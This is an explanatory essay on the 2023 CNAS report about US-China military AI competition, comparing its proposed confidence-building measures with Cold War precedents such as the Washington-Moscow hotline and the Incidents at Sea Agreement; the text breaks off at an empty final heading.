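# "U.S.-China Competition and Military AI" (CNAS, 2023) and Cold War confidence-building measures

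## What does the report say, and how could military AI make war more likely?

*U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) examines how the United States could lower the risk of war with China while both countries bring artificial intelligence into their armed forces. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it on July 25, 2023. Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan wrote it with Noah Greene. Stokes, the lead author, studies Chinese foreign and military policy and earlier worked on Joe Biden's national security staff in the White House when Biden was vice president, according to a biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, 2024), an advisory body to Congress. The report is meant for officials and scholars in the United States and allied countries, so it looks closely at China's approach to military AI and refers readers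 elsewhere for the American one, which affects the analysis in places.

"U.S.-China Competition and Military AI" proposes confidence-building measures, among other steps. These are measures such as notifications, exchanges of information or rules of conduct, which rivals adopt to prevent war by accident or misunderstanding without limiting their arsenals. Washington and Moscow developed the practice during the Cold War. CNAS (2021) had already explored its use for AI, arguing that all countries share an interest in avoiding unintended war.

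U.S.-China relations were poor when the report came out. President Biden had told China in 2021 to expect "extreme competition". Beijing cut off channels between the two governments after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. According to Lawfare, Chinese officials did not answer calls from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin when a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in early 2023. The two militaries reopened their lines of communication only late that year. ChatGPT, then less than eight months old, had shown how fast AI could progress once it matured. The report noted, however, that most major advances so far had been civilian.

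### The terms, and what China's military wants from AI

"U.S.-China Competition and Military AI" uses "military AI" to mean AI systems that armed forces can use for a range of purposes, from logistics to weapons. It defines "strategic risk" as an increased risk of armed conflict, or of the threat of nuclear war, between the United States and China. The wording comes from a joint statement on strategic stability that the American and Russian presidents issued in June 2021. The report avoids the phrase "strategic stability" because it also covers conventional war, and some analysts apply the phrase only to certain aspects of the nuclear balance. Analysts also define the phrase in competing ways.

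China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are pursuing what they call "intelligentization." Stokes (2024) describes it as the last of three stages in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, USCC testimony given six months after the report appeared and partly adapted from it. Mechanization gives the forces modern equipment, informatization links that equipment through networks, and intelligentization adds AI, quantum computing and other new technologies. In 2020 the Communist Party set a goal of speeding up all three together by 2027. Xi Jinping wants modernization "basically" complete by 2035 and a "world-class" military by mid-century.

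A theory of how to beat the United States lies behind these dates. PLA planners reason that the networks that give American forces their power also make those forces depend on one another. They think the PLA can attack the links, such as satellites, communications and supply systems, and leave the rest of the force unable to work together, without having to fight ship against ship. The PLA calls this concept multidomain precision warfare. AI matters so much to the plan because finding the weak points in the middle of a battle would require processing sensor data faster than people can.

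### Five pathways to conflict

Stokes and Sullivan identify five "pathways" by which military AI could raise the risk of war. Stokes laid them out for the USCC and called the list provisional.

Stokes thinks the most likely danger is that AI's combined improvements across the Chinese military could tip the military balance towards Beijing and raise the risk of conflict. The reason, which Stokes implies but does not state, is presumably that China's leaders would then feel surer of winning a war, over Taiwan for example. AI can help an army schedule repairs, move supplies, train people and make plans, so that it gets more fighting power for its money. These gains are hard to measure, and nobody can credit them to AI alone. Early improvements at the front are also modest. China is developing the FH-97A, an uncrewed "loyal wingman" that flies in a team with a crewed aircraft. It could improve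 on what a pilot does alone, but Stokes thinks a complete change in air combat would probably require fully autonomous aircraft. Stokes treats a Chinese advantage as dangerous and an American one as safe, but planners in Beijing would see it the other way round. Confidence-building measures can do little about this danger, since they leave each side free to arm.

The next pathway is military AI's effect on leaders' decisions in a crisis. It could leave them less time for decisions with very high stakes and supply them with bad information. A rival could also use it to disrupt their deliberations through large-scale information operations. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found a PLA request for an "intelligent deepfake system". It would collect video, audio,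 images and text in at least ten languages into a library of fake samples, and put faces from the library onto people in other footage. The PLA also requested decision-support systems, which sift information for commanders and help them choose what to do. Some would use news and social media from around the world to predict unrest or political tension.

In a hypothetical example of how such tools might interact, a forged video of troops mobilizing enters the other side's software as evidence, the software forecasts an attack, and a leader with little time believes the forecast. A CNAS commentary of March 2023 had already listed human overtrust in machines among the dangers of military AI. Probasco and colleagues think only that overreliance on decision-support systems could add to the risk of miscalculation, and that Washington may need new ways to signal its intentions to a government that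 interprets events partly through software.

Uncrewed autonomous systems are vehicles or vessels that carry no crew and use software to make some decisions without a human operator. Stokes distinguishes three kinds of escalation they could cause. Leaders may escalate deliberately by sending a drone where they would not send a pilot, because they expect fewer deaths or because the drone is better at the job. They may escalate inadvertently by using a drone in a way they think is harmless but the other side thinks is provocative. A drone may also malfunction and cause accidental escalation.

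In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an uncrewed American aircraft over the Black Sea. According to *Uncrewed but Confident*, published in War on the Rocks, these manoeuvres would have violated the agreement on incidents at sea that Washington and Moscow have had since 1972 if the American aircraft had carried a crew. The encounter is more relevant to uncrewed aircraft than to AI, because a human pilot made the provocative manoeuvres and, as Stokes warns, the lack of a crew indicates little about how far a machine can act by itself. Nobody can know, either, whether the Russian pilot would have held back from a crewed aircraft. But the encounter does expose a gap in the rules, and armed forces are buying more uncrewed aircraft and vessels every year.

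AI is well suited to intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, the work of watching an opponent, because much of it involves finding patterns in large amounts of data. One of Stokes's concerns is that AI could make new kinds of surveillance possible where states have few or no accepted norms. Stokes's testimony gives some surveillance balloons as an example, and the 2023 balloon showed how quickly a spying flight can turn into a political crisis.

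In the testimony, Stokes added a sixth item, which concerns nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy being unable to find and destroy all of a country's weapons in a first strike. Mobile missile launchers and submarines survive by hiding. If AI could combine data from enough sensors to track them, their owner would have reason to fear a disarming attack. In early 2024 Stokes described such tracking as theoretical, though possibly feasible in the medium term. Chinese experts fear that the United States will track China's weapons this way, and Stokes suggests that this fear may be one reason China is enlarging its arsenal. The PLA is interested in the same technology. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for tools to find objects under water, including software to recognize submarines by their sound and to build three-dimensional images of small underwater targets. They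 connect these requests with China's concern about American submarines, which are harder to detect than Chinese ones.

Command, control and communications, the last of the five, are the means by which commanders learn what their forces are doing and give them orders. AI can make these systems faster, but it can also help an opponent disrupt them, for instance through cyberattacks. Stokes worries about the combination. Suppose that in a crisis each side relies on fast, AI-assisted networks and believes the other can disable them. A commander who waits may lose the ability to fight at all, so striking while orders still get through seems safer. Two governments can feel this "use or lose" pressure at once, even if both would prefer peace. Probasco and colleagues show that the PLA has asked companies for both kinds of technology: a system to control more than 80 airborne assets simultaneously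 over distances greater than 200 miles, and AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications. Stokes expects Beijing to hesitate longer before using AI for strategic or political decisions, because the technology is immature and Chinese leaders insist on tight control of nuclear weapons.

Stokes puts no probability on any of these pathways, and other analysts see the risks differently. According to an article in China-US Focus, AI has become a new arena of military competition but is not merely a "catalyst for conflict". Military AI, according to the same article, often fails to deliver what it promises and can undermine an army's own performance. That could give a general who doubts the software a reason to be careful. In *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, attributes the most significant risks of Chinese AI to the political system that builds and deploys it. If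 that is right, better rules for encounters between the two militaries would not solve the main problem.

### How far has the PLA got?

Stokes and Sullivan wrote that most changes from AI would be "incremental and narrow" in the near and middle term, and that some might be "revolutionary and general" later. They added that, because of its secrecy, China could one day surprise the United States with a breakthrough.

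The PLA might also fall short, and Stokes gave the USCC several reasons. In earlier stages of modernization, China could copy or steal American and Russian technology. Intelligentization requires it to invent new weapons and new ways of using them, which is much harder, and American controls on technology exports add to the difficulty. The PLA lacks skilled people to run AI systems, and its branches tend to keep their projects to themselves. Stokes cited the Strategic Support Force, which appeared to control most of the PLA's AI development and might not want to share it. (Beijing dissolved that force in April 2024, two months after the testimony.) Corruption is another obstacle, and the cost of running the PLA's many new ships and aircraft as they age may crowd out spending on AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET survey of Chinese specialists' writings, found that they saw problems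 with data, sensors and testing standards, and that some doubted AI was trustworthy enough for war.

Politics could make China either more or less willing to rely on military AI. The Communist Party puts control of the army above other aims, and commanders may not trust a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. But Chinese leaders might trust a programmable machine more than they trust people. Stokes left the question open in 2024. Probasco and colleagues have since found that the PLA regards decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, which gives some support to the second possibility.

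Their study is the most detailed public evidence of what the PLA has been trying to acquire. It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests the authors examined had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. The requests exclude classified purchases and don't show whether any supplier delivered something that worked, so they are weak evidence of what the PLA has.

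Admiral Sam Paparo, who leads US forces in the Pacific, went further, telling the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that the PLA was already using AI to boost its combat power (The Washington Times, 2026). He thought the Chinese saw its value for targeting and for working out an adversary's intentions, but he named no particular system in the quoted remarks. The PLA seems to be experimenting with AI in nearly every field the 2023 report covers, though outsiders still cannot tell how much of it would work in a war. The forecast of incremental change fits the public record so far, but that record consists largely of small, unclassified projects and would look much the same if a larger secret project existed.

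Stokes and Sullivan group the possible American responses into three categories. The United States can compete by improving its own military AI and limiting China's, manage its own systems responsibly whatever Beijing does, or negotiate with China directly or in larger groups of countries. Competition is aimed mainly at the military balance. Confidence-building measures fall under negotiation and are meant to prevent wars that neither government would choose, which might begin with a malfunctioning drone or a warning that nobody had time to check.

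## How did the Cold War measures work, and what happened when the United States and China copied them?

The United States and the Soviet Union adopted their confidence-building measures one at a time, usually after a scare. In 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. In 1971 they agreed on what each would do about a nuclear accident, and in 1972 they wrote rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. From 1998, the United States and China tried several of the same ideas, with poorer results.

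### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev's first letter offering a way out took about half a day to reach John F. Kennedy. Two days later Moscow used the radio to announce that it would withdraw the missiles, because a broadcast was faster than a diplomatic cable. Both governments had suggested better communications earlier that year, but the Soviet Union had tied its proposal to a programme of complete disarmament. In December the United States proposed that they adopt such measures one at a time if they could not agree on a package. Six months later, in Geneva, they signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963).

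Each government ran the part of the line on its own territory and promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. An annex set out the equipment. A telegraph cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters for its own alphabet. Each government also prepared the tapes needed to decode its own messages and delivered them through the other's embassy in its own capital.

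The line carried text, and the red telephone of popular legend never existed. The memorandum gives no reason for choosing text. The usual explanation is that a written message leaves a record and gives translators and leaders time to think, while someone on the telephone may mishear or answer in anger.

The United States used the line during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 to keep the Soviets from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. On June 8, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the carrier aircraft heading for the scene were going only to investigate. Nobody can know how the Soviets would have interpreted those aircraft without the message, but both governments thought the line useful enough to keep improving it. A history attached to the *Agreement to Expand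 the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) records that they modernized it three times and that by the late 1980s it had satellite circuits and fax machines that could send maps.

### Nuclear accidents and missile launches

A hotline is of little use if neither side knows when to call. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with part of that problem during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. Early sessions showed that both delegations worried about accidental war, so they set up one working group on nuclear incidents and another on improving the hotline. The first group's work became the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971).

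The agreement requires each side to notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The owner of the weapon must try to make it harmless. Each side must also report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if the event could lead to war. Each must give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory towards the other country. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must act in a way that reduces the chance of misinterpretation, and may ask the other for information. The two sides send urgent messages over the hotline.

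The agreement does not provide for inspections, and each government promises to maintain its safeguards against unauthorized use only "as it deems necessary". It therefore relies on self-interest, since governments have good reason to ask about something strange on their radar and to explain when they have lost control of a weapon. Launch notices are easier to check because the other side's sensors will usually detect the launch.

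The 1971 rule on launches left gaps. Washington and Moscow narrowed them in 1988 with a separate agreement on long-range missiles fired from land or submarines. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) judge in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries to announce launches have proved durable and successful. They wrote after the last limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals had lapsed, so their evidence includes a period when broader arms control had failed.

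The talks also gave officials who knew the weapons a reason to keep meeting. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a standing commission to handle questions about their arms agreements, including the one on accidents. Either government could then raise a complaint there without first arranging a negotiation.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

American and Soviet crews harassed each other throughout the 1960s, as the Soviet navy expanded into waters where the US Navy had operated largely alone. Aircraft flew low over ships, captains deliberately bumped other ships, and both sides staged mock attacks. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan while it was keeping them away from an aircraft carrier. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes over the carrier USS *Essex*, killing its whole crew.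 Pedrozo (2012), a retired US Navy captain and lawyer who worked on the first maritime agreement with China, describes both episodes in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*.

Washington had already proposed talks that spring, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs negotiated the text in two nine-day sessions, away from most political attention, according to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. They left out submarine encounters at American insistence. The hardest dispute was over how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. The Soviets wanted fixed limits, while the US Navy would accept only general rules of conduct. Moscow gave way on the understanding that the parties could return to the question, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, and Russian officials were still raising it in 2017.

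The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) on May 25, 1972. Ships must keep well clear of one another and must not hinder the other side's formations. A ship shadowing another must stay at a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, and may not launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must approach cautiously, above all when a carrier is launching or recovering aircraft, and may not perform aerobatics over ships. Crews within sight of each other use agreed signals to tell the other side what they are doing. Each navy also gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of planned actions that could endanger ships or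 aircraft, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations of officers meet every year to review them. Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American side at the first review in 1973, told his team not to posture or look for secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians might be right. The meeting produced a protocol in which both sides promised not to stage mock attacks on civilian ships either. Eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

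### Did the agreement reduce incidents, or did détente?

Two years after INCSEA took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo, who takes the figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. The figures are hard to interpret without a definition of an incident or a count of how often the navies met. The decline is better established than its size, because the naval historian David Winkler also writes in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) that incidents dropped substantially in the agreement's first decade.

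The timing makes the cause hard to identify. INCSEA took effect at the height of détente, the easing of Soviet–American tension in the early 1970s, when leaders on both sides wanted the new relationship to succeed. The fleets may also have met less often. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes several "benign" years before American policy brought the two navies into closer contact again. The agreement did pass an early test in October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab–Israeli war and had no serious incident, although détente was still under way.

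The years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 are a better test, because détente was over but INCSEA was still in force. Trouble returned at first, and in April 1980 the United States alleged eight violations, most or all of them involving the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer argued that postponement would let the Soviets claim the agreement had been broken, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The reviews continued every year under Ronald Reagan. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings,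 "those practices stopped", and that the Americans had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers in return.

A worse crisis followed in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and the Soviet navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreck. The United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped, according to the American admiral in command, whom Winkler quotes in *Trust Began with a Lie*. Two years later Lehman said incidents were still far below the level of the 1960s and early 1970s.

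INCSEA is the likeliest reason that behaviour at sea stayed mostly professional in the 1980s, though most of the witnesses are American officers and officials who had a stake in the agreement. Détente probably helped to produce the agreement and its early success, but it cannot explain the professional behaviour of the 1980s. Fear of nuclear war is not enough to explain it either, since both sides feared war in the 1960s and still rammed each other's ships. The Soviet navy also had its own motive for keeping to the agreement. One American delegate thought that it prized INCSEA because direct dealings with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

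INCSEA worked less well when the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed the USS *Yorktown* and USS *Caron* off Crimea, where the Americans were asserting a right of passage through waters that Moscow claimed. The Soviet captains hit the American ships on purpose, so more rules on signalling would not have helped. The governments had to negotiate a shared interpretation of the right of passage, which they did the following year.

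### What Washington and Beijing adopted

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), signed in January 1998, borrowed INCSEA's meetings but not its rules. Officers from the two countries would meet each year to discuss safety at sea and in the air, with working groups and special meetings when needed. Some American admirals and scholars wanted a full INCSEA with China, but officials repeatedly refused. Pedrozo, who agreed with the refusal, argued that such an agreement would give the Chinese navy a status it had not earned and would not cover the civilian agencies and fishing boats that did most of the harassing. The first argument is weaker now that China has more warships than any other country, but the second still applies to China's coast guard and the fishing fleets that support it.

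On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its crew for eleven days. For the first hours, American officials could not reach a senior Chinese official by telephone. The MMCA had no procedure for such an emergency, and the American ambassador negotiated the crew's release. Officers did not discuss the collision under the MMCA until a special meeting in Guam in September. They discussed it again in Beijing in December.

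In 2008 the United States and China added a direct line between their defence ministries, called the defence telephone link. It carries voice, unlike the Soviet–American hotline. In practice officials arrange calls in advance, which makes the link less useful in an emergency. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that hotlines to China had rung for hours in an empty room.

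The United States and China finally agreed on rules in 2014. That April their navies, with those of other Pacific countries, adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea. It gives captains shared phrases and signals, and advises them not to aim weapons or fire-control radar at other ships. An official quoted in Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* conceded that the code would not stop a captain "intent on causing trouble". Later that year the two governments signed two memoranda with each other. Under one, they notify each other of major military activities, such as new defence policies. The other sets rules for encounters between military ships, which a 2015 annex extended to aircraft. Both memoranda are voluntary, and neither covers the Chinese coast guard.

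For a while China's behaviour at sea seemed to improve. Townshend and Medcalf, in *Shifting waters*, found that its navy and coast guard were taking fewer tactical risks than a few years earlier, and that Beijing was promoting confidence-building measures it had until recently refused to consider. The improvement did not last in the air. In October 2023 the Pentagon said Chinese pilots had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole decade before. The increase began in autumn 2021, when the rules were in force and the two militaries were still talking.

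After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cut several channels, including the MMCA meetings, annual defence policy talks and planned calls between regional commanders. It also refused a call from Lloyd Austin after an American fighter shot down the balloon on February 4, 2023. China's defence ministry later said it had refused because Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The equipment worked, but Beijing treated talking as a favour it could withhold. The Pentagon had faced a similar choice in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and had gone ahead with its planned meeting in Moscow.

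Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to reopen the channels. The two countries' most senior officers spoke that December, the MMCA group met in Hawaii the following April, and regional commanders held their first call in September 2024. Pentagon officials also reported fewer risky intercepts after the two presidents met. The rules had not changed, so politics seems to explain more of the drop than it did in the Soviet case, although the renewed talks may have helped. The channels stayed open after the change of administration in Washington. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, agreed to set up further military channels for calming incidents, and the MMCA group met again later that month. The two militaries were still talking at the start of 2026, but these arrangements don't prevent either government from cutting off contact again.

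### Why Beijing distrusts rules for encounters

Most of the dangerous encounters take place in or above China's exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from its coast. Beijing regards American surveillance there as a threat to its security, and said so after the 2001 collision. From its point of view, a rule that makes encounters safer leaves the surveillance in place and makes it less risky, so Washington can do more of it. By signing such a rule, China would also seem to accept that the American aircraft have a right to be there. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace.

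American officials reply that a country's sovereignty ends 12 nautical miles from its coast, and that beyond that line the law of the sea allows military activities, including surveillance. Pedrozo thinks the two readings of the law cannot be reconciled. Washington can point out that when China sent an intelligence ship to watch an American-led exercise off Hawaii in 2014, the US Navy accepted its right to be there. Countries can agree on rules of conduct without settling the legal question. INCSEA placed duties on both the watching ship and the ship being watched, and Moscow signed it without giving up its claims to coastal waters.

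But the Soviet Union got more from that bargain than China would. Soviet ships and aircraft followed the American fleet around the world, so safer surveillance helped both sides. By contrast, American aircraft patrol China's coast far more often than Chinese aircraft patrol America's. Moscow made a similar complaint in the late 1980s, when it proposed limits on where navies could operate, which Washington rejected. Lacy (1991), in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, a study for the Pentagon, concluded that geographic limits at sea favour the weaker naval power. The United States has consistently preferred rules about how ships behave to rules about where they may go, which suits a country whose navy operates near other countries' coasts.

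China's argument is weaker in practice because it depends on danger discouraging surveillance, and there is little evidence that it does. The United States resumed its surveillance flights off China within weeks of the EP-3 collision and was still flying them two decades later, when Chinese pilots were making risky intercepts at a record rate.

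## What did the report propose, and could it work?

Stokes and Sullivan end the 2023 CNAS report with nine recommendations to the US government. Three concern competition with China, two concern norms for the responsible use of military AI, and three concern negotiations with Beijing. The other is to reduce dangers that AI does not cause but could make worse because it is fast and unpredictable. For example, a close encounter between two human pilots might become more dangerous if AI left their commanders less time to resolve it.

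### Competition and norms

Stokes and Sullivan want Washington to slow China's progress in AI for military use and domestic repression, keep American military AI at the cutting edge, and devote more intelligence work to learning what the PLA can do. They want the restrictions on China to be bold, but narrow enough to avoid "self-defeating steps". Stokes told the USCC that the existing controls on advanced chips, limits on investment and sanctions on companies tied to the PLA were sensible, but that Washington would have to keep updating them as China found workarounds. The Pentagon might have to spend less on mature weapons to pay for future ones. Stokes also wanted intelligence agencies to track China's access to useful data, such as what Russia has learned from its combat systems in Ukraine and Syria.

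On norms, the report recommends developing rules and good practices for military AI, following them, and promoting them among allies and in international institutions. None of this requires China's consent. Stokes thinks the opportunity is unusual because military AI has no inherited rules. The main American effort is a political declaration on responsible military use, launched in 2023. It had 47 endorsements when Stokes testified in early 2024, and by May 2026 the United States and 54 other countries supported it.

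### Negotiating with Beijing

Stokes and Sullivan recommend that the United States negotiate confidence-building measures with China specific to military AI. They also want the United States to keep seeking crisis mechanisms that would apply whatever the cause, and to make military AI a "fundamental pillar" of diplomacy on nuclear weapons and strategic stability.

The summary of these recommendations cites no Cold War agreement as a model. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had drawn on such agreements in a 2021 CNAS paper, using the 1963 hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) as examples.

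General crisis mechanisms matter because an AI accident would probably reach leaders as an ordinary military incident, and they would need the same hotline to deal with it. The International Crisis Group also advises the two governments to make better use of existing hotlines and maritime rules, and to run simulations of how a crisis might escalate. But it finds that the governments disagree about whether reducing risk is desirable. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Beijing rarely uses the existing links in a crisis. If so, another link would achieve little by itself.

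The nuclear pillar is more contentious. AI could affect missile warning and submarine tracking, so nuclear negotiators can hardly ignore it. But a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns against bringing AI into official nuclear dialogue too early. A government might refuse to discuss how it commands its nuclear weapons until it received security guarantees, such as cuts in the other side's delivery systems. Those are much harder to agree on than AI safeguards, so disputes over them would delay progress on AI. The commentary favors separate, more technical talks on AI. That seems the safer way to begin with China, though nuclear weapons experts would still have to take part.

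### Three topics for early talks

In the testimony, Stokes advised Washington to keep its expectations of talks modest and listed three possible early topics: a risk hierarchy for military AI, an exchange of selected information about testing, and human control of actions related to nuclear weapons. Other authors have worked out more of the detail.

A risk hierarchy would be a shared list of military uses of AI, ordered by how dangerous the two governments think they are. Software that predicts when an engine needs repair would presumably come near the bottom, and anything that could launch a nuclear weapon near the top. Negotiators could then concentrate on the most dangerous uses. Even a failed attempt to agree on the list might be informative. If Chinese officials ranked submarine-tracking software far higher than American officials did, Washington would learn which of its programmes worried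 Beijing most.

There is no agreed way to produce the ranking. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings Institution publication by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, starts with the usual definition of risk as probability multiplied by seriousness. But no method of estimating the probability of a crisis caused by military AI is widely accepted. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee in which each kind of system might cause a crisis, but they will miss some. Or they could start with the systems closest to military use, which requires predicting how fast products will develop.

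The list would depend on the method chosen. Decision-support software ranks high on readiness because the PLA is already trying to buy it. Finding submarines with AI ranks lower on readiness, since Stokes still considered it theoretical in 2024, but very high on seriousness. Sisson sees no reason to trust one method more than another, and argues that the lack of a clear choice should not delay talks.

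Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant, agrees that no one can calculate the probabilities from the data. Sun suggests giving priority to systems that are nearly ready while watching for immature ones that suddenly advance. That would be workable, because negotiators need only a few cases that both sides consider dangerous and can find those without a complete ranking. But Sun thinks that no ranking, however sophisticated, will produce stability without political trust.

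The second topic is test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the checks a military makes before it relies on a system. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that countries publish how they test military AI without revealing what particular systems can do. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other countries to conduct them without sharing its own. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who responded to Sisson, would have the U.S. and Chinese militaries exchange their testing principles and documents describing their procedures, but no code.

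An exchange like this could give PLA officers who want more testing an argument to use with their superiors. It could also help the PLA build better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre recognize this dilemma. American planners would have to decide whether they fear an unreliable Chinese system more than an effective one. Sharing only general procedures would limit the danger, but it would also limit what each side learns, and neither could confirm that the other follows its stated procedures.

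The last topic is keeping a human in the loop, so that a system cannot act until a person approves. For nuclear weapons, Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement ruling out any automatic trigger, including a "dead hand" that retaliates if the leadership has died. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated version. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want such a system, and it may be more tempted to strike first without one. Still, most states would sign only if they already kept humans in control, so Horowitz and Scharre think the others would lose little if one cheated.

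In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping accepted the principle of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Stokes's wording, "actions related to nuclear weapons", is broader and could include warning and targeting. Ensuring that the human has real control is harder. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft although humans were in the loop both times, according to CNAS (2026). Automation had contributed to the operators' poor understanding of what the system was doing. Sun similarly complains that the human in many such arrangements does little more than give formal approval. A useful agreement would therefore have to specify what information the person receives, how long they have to consider it, and whether they can realistically refuse.

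### Extending the rules to drones

The proposal closest to INCSEA is Horowitz and Scharre's "international autonomous incidents agreement", which they offered as an idea for study. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave around other countries' forces. Governments might also share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their officers could consult about incidents, perhaps over a dedicated hotline.

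Another of Horowitz and Scharre's models is maritime prize law, which developed in Europe from the 12th century. Warships and privateers were often out of contact with home, so the law settled in advance which ships they could attack and how they had to treat the crews. A drone that has lost its radio link also has to rely on instructions given earlier. Prize law broke down when submarines arrived, because a submarine that surfaced to obey the rules exposed itself to attack. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the best rules are those that would leave either side worse off if it broke them. A country might declare, for example, that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires on them. If every navy did the same, none would have a reason to shoot first.

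Few people had worked on such ideas. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. After one workshop, a participant guessed that people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems than on all previous days combined.

Thomas Shugart, a former US Navy submarine officer, offers a more detailed plan in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). Washington would first announce rules for its own uncrewed craft, together with allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. It would then negotiate small additions to the rules for encounters in existing US–China maritime talks. A later, fuller agreement would provide radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could communicate with uncrewed ones, forbid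 either side from blinding the other's navigation sensors, and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft. Either country could suspend everything except the nuclear rule at any time.

Starting alone has some value for the United States even if China never joins. Breaking Defense (2024), in its account of Shugart's plan, explained that careful drivers have fewer accidents overall, even though a reckless driver can still hit them.

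Shugart differs from Horowitz and Scharre mainly in what he thinks a rule can govern. Horowitz and Scharre focus on autonomous systems and consider marking them with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. Shugart covers all uncrewed craft, including those steered remotely, and thinks outsiders cannot readily tell whether software or a person is in control. Outsiders can check a drone's position, speed, lights and everyday behaviour, but not how its makers have programmed it to respond to an attack, which makes the promise to shoot second difficult to rely on. Shugart's narrower approach looks more practical for two navies that distrust each other.

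Both proposals include geographic limits. Horowitz and Scharre mention possibly keeping autonomous systems out of other countries' exclusive economic zones, and Shugart suggests exclusion zones for armed drones. China would probably like the first idea, since it objects to American surveillance in its zone. The US Navy would probably reject it for the same reason, as it rejected fixed distances in the INCSEA talks.

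Shugart acknowledges that either government might abandon these measures in a serious crisis, partly because destroying a drone lets a leader show resolve without killing anyone, and that violations could give the other side an excuse to escalate. Indian and Chinese troops fought deadly clashes in 2020 despite several agreements to reduce tension along their border. The soldiers mostly used fists and clubs, however, and both CNAS papers suggest that the agreements kept the death toll down by discouraging firearms.

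### What Stokes and his colleagues added later

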